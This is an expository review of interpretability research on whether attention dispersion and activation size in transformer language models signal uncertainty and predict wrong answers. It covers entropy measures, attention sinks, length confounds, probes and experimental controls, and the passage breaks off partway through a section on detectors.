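# Attention dispersion and activation magnitude as signals of uncertainty in transformer language models

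## How does a transformer predict a word, and what is its uncertainty?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Some of its predictions are nearly certain and others are little better than guesses, and people who rely on the output want to be able to tell them apart. The final probabilities give one indication of the model's uncertainty. Researchers have also looked for signs of uncertainty inside the network, in attention dispersion, which is how widely the model spreads its attention over the prompt, and activation magnitude, which is the length of the vectors that its layers compute. They hypothesize that both rise when the model lacks what it needs for a confident prediction.

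### From text to probabilities

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. Each layer then reads each token's vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at a given layer the hidden state. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token.

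A layer has two parts, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The first is the attention block, which consists of several attention heads, the only components that move information from one token to another. In a decoder-only model, the usual kind for generating text, a head at position $i$ has access only to that position and the ones before it. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole prompt, and the model makes its prediction there.

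From the vector at position $i$ the head computes a query $q_i$, and from every visible position $j$ a key $k_j$. The dot product of the two measures how well they match, and a softmax turns the matches into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head. The head then adds $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ to the residual stream, where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of the vector at position $j$. The weights are positive and sum to one, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. If four tokens have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.71 and the others about 0.10 each. If all four scores are equal, each token gets 0.25, whether all four match the query well or none does.

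The MLP then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to get a list of neuron activations $n_u$, and multiplies by a second matrix. The result is a sum $\sum_u n_u w_u$, in which each neuron contributes a fixed vector $w_u$ scaled by its activation. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of the MLP as a memory, in which each neuron detects a pattern in its input and $w_u$ is the content associated with that pattern.

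Both parts write by addition, so the hidden state after the last layer $L$ is the starting vector plus every component update along the way:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{MLP}} \right)$$

A final normalisation rescales this sum to a standard length. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the result into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities: $p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(L)}))$. The model generates longer text by repeatedly picking a token from this distribution, appending it to the text and running again.

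*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the normalisation discards the length of the final hidden state, so multiplying that vector by ten leaves the prediction unchanged. The length of a single update can still affect the prediction, because the rescaling doesn't change the hidden state's direction. If one MLP writes a vector that is long compared with the rest of the sum, it pulls the total towards its own direction.

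### Output entropy and its blind spots

The standard measure of how undecided the final distribution is, and the one that any internal signal has to compete with, is its Shannon entropy, here called output entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w) \log p(w)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of three others, it is about 0.17 (using natural logarithms), and with four equally likely tokens it is 1.39. Entropy measures spread over tokens rather than answers, so a model that splits its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10" has high entropy at the first token even though both answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a popular variant, avoids this by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning before measuring the spread.

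A model's answer can be unreliable for different reasons, and output entropy does not reflect them all equally. One reason is missing context. If the prompt is "According to the passage above, the bridge opened in the year" and someone has deleted the passage, the probability may spread over many years, but this is not guaranteed. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Why Don't You Know?* They took questions with a single right answer and removed a detail that the answer depended on. The models almost never asked for the detail and instead answered based on one interpretation. The usual uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on questions that the models simply got wrong.

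The prompt "In 1911 the postmaster of Ambleside was Mr" leaves out no necessary detail and has one right answer, but the model probably never learned it. When knowledge is missing in this way, output entropy usually does rise. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes the output distribution as drifting towards uniform when a model does not know the answer to a difficult question.

Entropy rises predictably when a prompt has several correct answers, even if the model knows them all. "Name an animal that lives in the desert" has many good answers. If the model divides its probability evenly among $N$ of them, the entropy is $\log N$, so eight animals give 2.08, assuming each animal is one token. Goloburda and colleagues make the same point with "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that knows both factions and divides its probability evenly between them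 still has an entropy of 0.69.

In the last case, the model is simply wrong. It continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" and puts 95% of its probability there, so output entropy is low even though the answer is false. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls false answers delusions when a model holds them with unusually high belief. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly and put them in a slightly different prompt, for instance one in the voice of a child with a school project. Some answers became false. Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, between 10% and 40% of those false answers had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore know a fact, answer wrongly and still be confident, which is why *HACK* (2025) sorts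 hallucinations (false or unsupported output) on separate axes for knowledge and certainty.

An older scheme divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing predicted, and no further information removes it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which 50% is the best possible forecast. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. The uncertainty is aleatoric in the desert animals example and epistemic in the postmaster example. The deleted passage is harder to classify, because no amount of training would help with the prompt as it stands, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty, but restoring the passage removes the uncertainty. Liang and colleagues note that the boundary depends on what counts as the input, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026)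 calls the two-way split too crude for language models.

"Sydney" fits even less well. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, counts confident falsehoods as epistemic failures because reliable knowledge is lacking. But if uncertainty means spread in the model's prediction, they involve hardly any. This difference in definition probably explains much of the disagreement over whether a signal "detects uncertainty."

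### Why studies test against correct answers

Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictive state and say it has no ground truth, so nobody can check whether the true value on a given question was 0.3 or 0.7. Researchers can check whether the answer was right, so they measure how well the uncertainty score predicts that. Of the 159 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey, 146 use correctness as a target. Only 11 test whether an answer is based on the supplied context, and three test whether the question could be answered as posed.

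Correctness is a workable substitute for uncertainty under some conditions, and it works best on questions with one clear answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses factual and mathematical benchmarks for that reason and treats any remaining ambiguity as negligible. Even on these questions, a signal loses points when it correctly marks a lucky guess as a guess, or when it accurately indicates that the model was confident in a wrong answer. The results also depend on what counts as correct. When a question lacked a vital detail, Goloburda and colleagues accepted only a request for clarification. A grader who looks for matching words will mark some answers differently from one who compares meanings.

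Many studies put a probe between the internal values and the correctness label. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is a list of internal values, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned during training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. In van Dijk's probe, $x$ has one entry per attention head, which measures how far that head's attention weights are from uniform. A researcher might run a model on 1,000 questions, mark the answers right or wrong, fit the probe on 800 of them and test it on the other 200.

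This is a good test of whether the values carry any information about errors, but it reveals little about what that information is. Training gives each entry whatever sign best predicts errors. If wrong answers went with tighter attention in some head, contrary to the hypothesis, training would reverse the sign of that head's weight and the probe would do just as well. The probe can also pick up anything else that tends to accompany wrong answers, such as their length.

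The usual measure of an uncertainty score is AUROC, the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher score. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.17 would mean that the score is just as informative but tends to be higher for right answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would not change it. It therefore cannot show whether the scores are calibrated, for example whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error.

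### The two claims

The hypothesis joins two claims that could easily come apart.

The dispersion claim is that when a model lacks what it needs for a confident prediction, its attention heads spread their weights more evenly over the available tokens. Intuitively, if the prompt contains the relevant name or date, one key matches the query much better than the rest, and the softmax gives it most of the weight. Otherwise, the scores are nearly equal and the weights flatten out. Van Dijk suggests that attention focuses on informative tokens when the model has reliable knowledge and becomes diffuse when it does not. But he also proposes a rival idea, that hallucinations arise when attention concentrates heavily on misleading tokens, in which case the most dangerous errors would have the least dispersion. The softmax explanation also seems to fit missing context better than missing knowledge.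 A fact that the model should supply from its own parameters may never have been a token in the prompt, so it is less obvious why attention should change when the fact is missing.

According to the magnitude claim, attention blocks and MLPs write longer vectors into the residual stream when the model is uncertain. The intuition is that later layers have more to correct when the early layers have not already assembled a clear answer. But the opposite is just as easy to argue. If MLPs act as memories, a familiar input activates strong pattern detectors and produces a large write, while an unfamiliar input activates few and produces a small one. The architecture alone does not determine which effect is larger.

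The cleanest test of dispersion keeps the question fixed and replaces the passage that contains the answer with an irrelevant one of the same length, because the entropy of attention weights can grow with the number of tokens alone. Attention should be flatter with the irrelevant passage, in heads that the researcher named beforehand. To test magnitude, the researcher compares updates from the same component at the same token position in two prompts, one that requires a fact the model has learned and one that requires a fact it has not learned. The update vectors should be longer in the second prompt, and a change in direction alone would not count as evidence. In both tests, the difference must have the predicted sign and must hold up in other models and datasets. A probe's high AUROC does not establish this by itself.

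Intervention would add a different kind of support. Liang and colleagues suggest that if a signal has a causal role, changing it should change what the model does. One could flatten a head's attention weights, or increase the size of an MLP's update, and measure whether output entropy changes. A change would show that the quantity affects confidence, but not whether its natural variation is informative to an observer.

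The remaining two cases serve as checks. A signal that rises on the desert animals is tracking the number of options rather than something missing. "Sydney" is the hardest test and potentially the most useful, because output entropy is low and an internal warning would add information that the entropy does not give. Yet if the model simply learned the wrong capital, its computation need not differ from the "Paris" case, and there is no obvious reason for either signal to rise. The errors that Simhi and colleagues collected are better candidates, because the model could have produced the right answer.

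## How is the spread of attention measured, and what else changes it?

To test the dispersion claim, researchers need to measure how widely an attention head spreads its weights. They usually use Shannon entropy, which also measures uncertainty in the model's output, but compute it from attention weights instead of word probabilities. Attention entropy is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because prompt length, the presence of a start marker and the head's normal function can all change it while the model's uncertainty stays the same.

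### Three formulas and a ten-token example

For a head at position $i$ that can attend to $T$ tokens, the attention entropy is

$$H(a_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

Like output entropy, attention entropy is zero when one token receives all the attention and highest when attention is spread evenly. The maximum over $T$ tokens is $\log T$, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

The order-2 Rényi entropy has the same range but squares the weights first, so it depends mostly on the largest ones:

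$$H_2(a_i) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{ij}^2$$

The exponential of the order-2 Rényi entropy, $1/\sum_j a_{ij}^2$, gives the effective number of tokens a head attends to. If a head gives equal weight to $m$ tokens and none to the others, the result is $m$.

Divergence from uniform runs the other way, from zero for perfectly flat weights to $\log T$ for a single token. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the head's weights and weights of $1/T$ on every token, which simplifies to

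$$D(a_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{ij} \log \frac{a_{ij}}{1/T} = \log T - H(a_i)$$

At a fixed $T$, this measure contains the same information as Shannon entropy, but when $T$ varies, one head can be more diffuse than another by one measure and less diffuse by the other.

The table applies all three to some simple patterns of weights.

| Pattern of weights | Shannon entropy | Order-2 Rényi entropy | Divergence from uniform |
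|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 10 tokens | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 0.9 on the first of 10 tokens, the rest even | 0.54 | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| The same head with the first token dropped and the weights renormalised | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Even over 100 tokens | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0 |
| 0.9 on the first of 100 tokens, the rest even | 0.78 | 0.21 | 3.82 |

The head with 0.9 of its weight on the first token looks sharply focused by raw entropy. This is misleading if that token is a start marker with no content, because the head gives the nine real words equal weight. Equal weights over 100 tokens also give twice the entropy of equal weights over 10, although neither head favors any token. Raw entropy therefore means little without the number of visible tokens and the weight on the first one.

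The effect of the first token can be worked out exactly. If $s$ is its weight and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other weights after renormalising, then

$$H = \underbrace{-s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)}_{\text{first token against the rest}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and ten tokens, raw entropy is 0.33 nats if the remaining weight all falls on one token and 0.54 nats if it is spread evenly over the nine tokens after the first. Dispersion among those nine tokens can therefore change entropy by only 0.22 nats. Lowering $s$ from 0.9 to 0.8, with the remaining weight still even, raises entropy from 0.54 to 0.94 nats. In such a head, raw entropy mostly measures how much weight the first token has.

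### Averaging over heads, layers and tokens

A model produces one set of weights for every head at every position, and most studies reduce these to a few numbers. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, average over everything. With $L$ layers of $N$ heads each, their measure is in essence

$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{L\,N\,(T-1)} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\sum_{t=2}^{T} H\!\left(a_t^{(\ell,h)}\right)$$

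The sum starts at the second position because the first can attend only to itself.

Averaging entropy over positions mixes values with different maximums, because early tokens can attend to fewer others. A head with even weights has an entropy of 2.30 at the tenth token but an average of 1.68 over positions two to ten. For a one-word answer, measuring at the last position of the prompt is more direct, because the model makes its prediction there. In a longer answer, each generated token has its own set of weights and $T$ grows by one each time, so long answers tend towards higher entropy whether they are right or wrong.

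Averaging over heads can hide an effect. In a model with 1,024 heads, if the entropy of ten heads rises by one nat and the others don't change, the mean rises by only about 0.01 nats. Changes in opposite directions cancel. The result also depends on whether the researcher averages entropies or weights. If two heads each put all their weight on a single token, but on different tokens, the mean of their entropies is zero. Averaging the weights first and then taking the entropy gives 0.69 nats, because the heads attend to different tokens, even though each is focused on one.

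The alternative is to select particular heads, but it is hard to know what they do. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 over a broad range of text. One head, which earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line, also connected the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. The paper concludes that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. A head whose entropy tracks errors on trivia questions may therefore be doing something unrelated on legal documents, and its entropy would need to be tested again there.

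### Attention sinks

The head with 0.9 on its first token is realistic. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as having an attention sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its weight on average. By that standard, 99% of the heads in Meta's Llama 3 8B had one, as did 77% of those in OpenAI's older GPT-2 XL. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter threshold of 0.8, which 46% of heads exceeded in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405B version. The first token is usually a marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own. Sinks don't depend on sensible text either. When Gu and colleagues used random tokens as input, 91% of the heads in Llama 3 8B still had one.

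This happens in large part because the softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, so the head cannot switch off completely. It can come close by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is very short, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues show this in a head of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to an apostrophe when that was the previous token, and otherwise to the start marker. In their example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

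Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models need an attention sink to solve one toy task. The model must output the average of the content vectors so far at a special trigger token, and zero at every other position. If a one-layer model put noticeable weight on content tokens at the ordinary positions, it would have to shrink those tokens' value vectors to almost nothing to keep its output there near zero, and then it could not produce their average at the trigger. As the error approaches zero, the weight on the start marker at ordinary positions must therefore approach one. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in some layer at some position. A model can solve the task with no weight on the marker if the softmax is replaced with ReLU, a function whose outputs need not sum to one.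 Gu and colleagues got a matching result in training, where models of up to a billion parameters with unnormalised sigmoid attention developed no sinks.

Barbero and colleagues give another reason for so many heads to be inactive. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and in a deep model with a long context this can make the tokens' vectors nearly indistinguishable. A sink limits this mixing. They changed one word of a prompt from "greatest" to "best" in Gemma 7B, and the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the start marker was removed. They also trained small models on contexts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became common at longer lengths.

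Sinks can reverse the relationship the dispersion claim predicts. The intuition behind the claim was that when no key matches the query, the scores are nearly equal and the weights flatten out. In a head with a sink, the start marker scores highest when nothing else matches, so the weight goes there and raw entropy falls. Low entropy can then mean either that the query matched the relevant name or date, or that it matched nothing in the passage.

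A head's use of its sink also depends on the kind of text. Ran-Milo describes a head in Llama 2 7B, first documented by Guo and colleagues, that is active on code but puts its attention on the first token in Wikipedia text. In a dataset of programming and history questions, that head's entropy would mainly reflect the subject of the question. If the model also made more errors on one subject, the entropy would seem to predict errors. Gu and colleagues found that the share of heads with a sink hardly differed across 17 types of text, so average entropy over the whole model may be less affected by the kind of text than a single head's entropy.

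Dropping the first token and renormalising removes most of the distortion, but not all of it, because a few other words of little meaning can also act as sinks, and their positions vary. Also, if the first token had a weight of 0.99, the renormalised entropy describes only the remaining 0.01 of the attention, which may have hardly any effect on the output. Reporting $s$ and $H_{\text{rest}}$ separately is more informative.

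Deleting the start marker from the prompt itself is a different operation, and it harms the model's predictions. In small models that Barbero and colleagues had trained with the marker always in first place, omitting it reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. If the marker is accidentally omitted in part of an experiment, that part will show both flatter attention and worse predictions, which is the pattern expected if the dispersion claim were true.

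Entropies from different architectures are not comparable either. Rizwan and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a gate to each head's output, so that the head could contribute nothing, cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. They did not see this effect in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters.

### Context length

Each doubling of the number of visible tokens raises the maximum entropy by 0.69 nats. A real head's entropy need not rise with the maximum, but Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every softmax head's attention must eventually flatten as its input grows.

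The proof rests on the gap $\delta$ between the highest and lowest query–key scores. Among $n$ tokens, a weight is largest when its own score is at the top of the range and all the others are at the bottom, and smallest in the opposite case. This gives

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \le a_{ij} \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

If $\delta$ stays below some fixed limit, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. A transformer has such a limit. Its vocabulary is finite, so the starting vectors lie in a bounded region, and continuous layers with softmax attention keep all later vectors in bounded regions too, no matter how long the text is. *SEMA* (2025), a paper on attention for images, makes a similar argument for other ways of normalising scores and also covers differential attention, which subtracts one set of weights from another.

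How soon this matters depends on the head. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average gap in Gemma 2B was 5.7. With that gap, the largest possible weight is 0.75 among 100 tokens but only 0.07 among 4,000. The widest gap in the same model was 14.8, and a head with that gap could still put over 0.99 of its weight on one token of the file. It would take more than two million tokens to force its largest weight below 0.5. The theorem rules out sharp attention in the limit, but at ordinary lengths only some heads have to flatten. Sinks also weaken with length. Gu and colleagues found fewer heads above their threshold in longer sequences, and they advise fixing the length, for example at 64 tokens, before making comparisons.

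Flat attention can accompany wrong answers for this reason alone. Veličković and colleagues trained a one-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. As the sets grew, its attention weights flattened and its accuracy fell, from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Sharpening the weights by an amount that depended on their entropy, without retraining the model, raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 to 57.7%. This suggests that flattening causes some of the errors, though the gain is small. On large sets the wrong item sometimes has the highest score, and giving all the weight to the highest-scoring item would lower accuracy. The model had the context and knowledge it needed, since the answer was always in the input, but the large sets contained too many other items.

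Correcting entropy for length with a formula is no real substitute for comparing prompts of equal length, because a correction that suits one head misleads about another. Divergence from uniform, which is $\log T$ minus the entropy, works for a head that always spreads its attention evenly over the whole prompt. But a head that always gives equal weight to the latest 50 tokens has an entropy of 3.91 at any length above that, and its divergence from uniform rises from 0.69 in a prompt of 100 tokens to 3.00 in one of 1,000. Dividing entropy by $\log T$ has the same flaw, giving 0.85 in the shorter prompt and 0.57 in the longer one. Either correction would make this head look more focused in the longer prompt, even though it behaves identically in both.

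### Heads that are diffuse by design

The head with a 50-token window has close relatives in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. Six of the twelve heads in its first layer spread their weight over roughly the latest 50 tokens, with less weight on more distant ones. For a given current token, their weights are approximately a product of two factors:

$$a_{ij} \approx \frac{p_{ij}\, f(x_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} p_{im}\, f(x_m)}$$

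The positional kernel $p_{ij}$ depends only on token positions, while the factor $f(x_j)$ depends only on which token is at position $j$. Scaled to sum to one, the kernel is the attention pattern the head would produce if all the tokens were identical. These six heads have wide kernels, so they add something like a weighted word count of the recent text to the residual stream. MLP neurons then use this summary to recognise, for instance, British spelling or religious writing.

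For such a head, wide attention is a sign of normal operation, because an average over many words is more stable than an average over a few. If the words behave like independent draws, the order-2 Rényi entropy measures this stability directly, since the variance of the denominator is proportional to $\sum_j p_{ij}^2$, which is one over the effective number of tokens.

These heads respond to content, so their entropy can affect comparisons of the same head across prompts, whereas a constant high entropy would not. One of the six gives more weight to keywords than to common words such as "the", so its weights change with the density of keywords. Two other heads in that layer put almost all their weight on earlier copies of the current token. Their entropy is zero with one earlier copy and 1.39 with four that share the weight equally. Repetition alone therefore raises the entropy, even though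 it may well make the next word easier to predict.

This breakdown covers one layer of a small model. Position and content are harder to separate in later layers, so it is less clear how many heads there spread their attention widely as part of their normal function.

### Weights and the vectors they multiply

How much a token contributes to a head's output depends on more than its attention weight. The head multiplies the weight by a vector computed from the token, so even a large weight contributes little if the vector is short. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the length of the product, $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, where $a_{ij}$ is the weight and $f(x_j)$ is the token's vector after the head's value and output transformations.

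They used BERT, an earlier transformer in which tokens can attend in both directions, and 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separator tokens and punctuation marks had very large weights but generally made small contributions. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the vector's length was −0.69, so shorter vectors tended to offset larger weights. For ordinary words it was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but a word's frequency had almost no relation to its weight. BERT differs from the models that generate text today, but the offsetting effect of short vectors seems to carry over, since Gu and colleagues found that the first token in Llama 3 8B also has unusually short value vectors.

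One can build this into a measure of dispersion by replacing each weight with the token's share of the total contribution:

$$b_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|}{\sum_{m} a_{im}\,\|f(x_m)\|}$$

Suppose the first of the ten tokens in the earlier example has a vector one tenth as long as the others. Weighting attention by vector length lowers that token's share from 0.9 to 0.47 and raises the entropy from 0.54 to 1.85. This weighting discounts sinks gradually, including those that are not at the start. It still ignores direction, so two long contributions that point in opposite directions count in full even though they cancel in the sum.

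Even with value-weighting, attention to a token can be hard to interpret, because by the middle layers the token's vector contains information that earlier heads brought there from other tokens. Luger and colleagues found a head that, at the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", put a weight of 0.87 on an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at that "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Discarding attention to short function words as noise would have hidden this effect.

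### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already debating what attention weights mean before the current models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with one attention layer, which read text word by word and then classified it or answered questions about it. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither held consistently. The weights' rank correlation with a gradient-based measure, which tracks how sensitive the output is to each word, was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the largest weight was on "waste", but Jain and Wallace constructed another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave virtually the same prediction.

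Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. The network's attention and its other parameters were trained together, but Jain and Wallace had replaced only the attention weights, separately for each text, and had not shown that any single trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

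In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models whose attention always stayed uniform. On news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, but on hospital notes about diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then retrained the normal model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance, and the weights varied a lot on some of the diabetes notes. In another test, they gave fixed weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.753 with the original attention weights, 0.503 with weights from a model trained to produce misleading attention, and 0.404 with uniform weights. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

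The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the dispute unlikely to be resolved soon. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied the effect of attention maps on people and found them ineffective at increasing human trust and reliance, even on tasks where the weights agreed with other measures of importance.

Much of this does not matter for an uncertainty signal, which only has to vary with what it predicts and need not explain anything. The entropy of the attention weights the model produced is the same even if other weights would have given the same answer. Whether users find attention maps convincing is also irrelevant.

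The weak correlation with importance matters more because the dispersion claim assumes that concentrated attention means the head has located something relevant. Jain and Wallace's results weaken that assumption, at least for recurrent networks. If the assumption is false, entropy might still predict errors for some other reason, but there would be less cause to expect the same relation in a new model. The tests with uniform weights and repeated training are also relevant. If making a head's weights uniform changes nothing, their spread is not a cause of the model's uncertainty. If models from repeated training runs differ in spread on the same prompt, a threshold that works for one may fail for another.

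### Controls for a fair test

A study of attention dispersion that aims to say something about uncertainty needs at least these controls:

- The prompts in a comparison have the same number of tokens, the same start marker and the same final words. If the lengths have to vary, the study also reports how well length alone predicts the outcome.
- When the researcher removes the needed information, the rest of the passage stays as it was. "The bridge opened in 1932" can become "The bridge opened in spring", with filler to keep the length equal. An entirely unrelated passage would also remove the words that repeat those in the question, and some heads respond to repetition.
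- The weight on sinks and the entropy of the remaining weights appear as separate results, since uncertainty could move them in opposite directions. A value-weighted version shows whether the result depends on tokens that contribute almost nothing.
- The researcher chooses heads, layers and the expected direction of the effect on one set of prompts and tests them on another. Among 1,024 heads with no real effect, about 51 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.
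- The comparison stays within one type of text, and the researcher then repeats it on other types and on at least one other model.
- If the study also flattens or sharpens heads to test for a causal role, it does the same to randomly chosen heads as a baseline.

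## Does attention spread out when a model answers wrongly?

Researchers have built several detectors that predict wrong answers from attention weights, and most of them beat chance. This does not yet support the dispersion claim, which is that attention is flatter in wrong answers than in right ones. Most of the detectors rely on a trained probe, which would perform equally well if attention were sharper in wrong answers. Researchers have to determine the direction from other evidence in each study, and their findings conflict.

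### Flatter attention in wrong answers

The clearest support comes from Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*. They decided in advance that higher entropy should mean a higher chance of error, and then tested a plain average over all heads with no probe. Their method, Head Entropy, converts the order-2 Rényi entropy $H_2$ to a scale from 0 to 1:

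$$\text{tr}(J) = 1 - e^{-H_2} = 1 - \sum_j a_j^2$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of the softmax, a matrix of how much each attention weight changes when a query–key score changes slightly. Its trace is the sum of the diagonal entries $a_j(1-a_j)$, where $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$. The trace is 0 when one token gets all the weight and close to 1 when a head spreads its weight over many tokens. It is about 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.5 for two equal weights, so a small change in the scores shifts flat attention more.

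Ostmeier and colleagues argue that the attention patterns behind well-learned associations settle during training. If a little more training would still change a pattern, the answer that depends on it probably has little support in the training data. In their example, a model correctly computes an aspirin dose from a child's weight but fails to account for the warning that feverish children should not take aspirin. They suggest that its attention is sharp where it links the weight to the dose and diffuse where it should link the weight to the warning.

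Ostmeier and colleagues tested the part about training on five checkpoints of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, using 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Between checkpoints, $\text{tr}(J)$ fell further on the tenth of questions whose right answer gained the most probability than on the middle 80%. The difference was statistically clear but tiny, 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. There was no corresponding rise in $\text{tr}(J)$ on the questions whose right answer lost the most probability. They acknowledge that the size of a real training update depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they did not measure.

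The main experiment covered five models and five datasets. The average over heads, which requires no training, reached a mean AUROC of 0.736. It did best on MATH competition problems (0.879) and medical multiple-choice questions (0.806), and worst on FEVER, a claim verification task (0.632). Because the sign was fixed beforehand, any AUROC above 0.5 means attention was flatter in wrong answers.

The result varied a lot between models, from 0.80 to 0.82 for three sizes of Qwen3 and 0.73 for Gemma-4-12B to only 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is hardly better than guessing. Llama was the only one of the five models that did not write out its reasoning before answering. Ostmeier and colleagues do not determine why its result was lower.

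Text length is one possible explanation. The reasoning averaged between 154 and 519 tokens, depending on the model and dataset, and the answer tokens can attend to all of it. If a model reasons for longer on harder questions, its wrong answers come at the end of longer texts, where attention tends to be flatter anyway. The study also limited generation to 768 tokens and removed cut-off answers only from the training data. Any such answers in the test data would be long and probably wrong. The study did not include text length among its nine baselines, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain among texts of equal length.

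Attention sinks affect this measure much as they affect raw entropy. In a head with 0.9 of its weight on the start marker, $\text{tr}(J)$ is 0.18 or 0.19 however the remaining weight is spread over nine words, but it rises to about 0.36 if the marker's weight drops to 0.8. A higher average in wrong answers could therefore mean that more heads are active, not that heads are spreading their attention over the words because none of them matches.

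### Extreme concentration in wrong answers

Van Dijk's results partly suggest the opposite. In Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, he measured each head's divergence from uniform attention at every generated token and averaged it over the answer. His probe used lasso regularisation, which sets most weights to zero and leaves a short list of useful heads.

The probe predicted correctness well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several passages) and 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its AUROC was 0.95 for Qwen but 0.77 for Llama and 0.79 for Mistral. The TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral are identical to three decimals in AUROC, accuracy and calibration error, including the standard deviations, so one row may have been copied by mistake.

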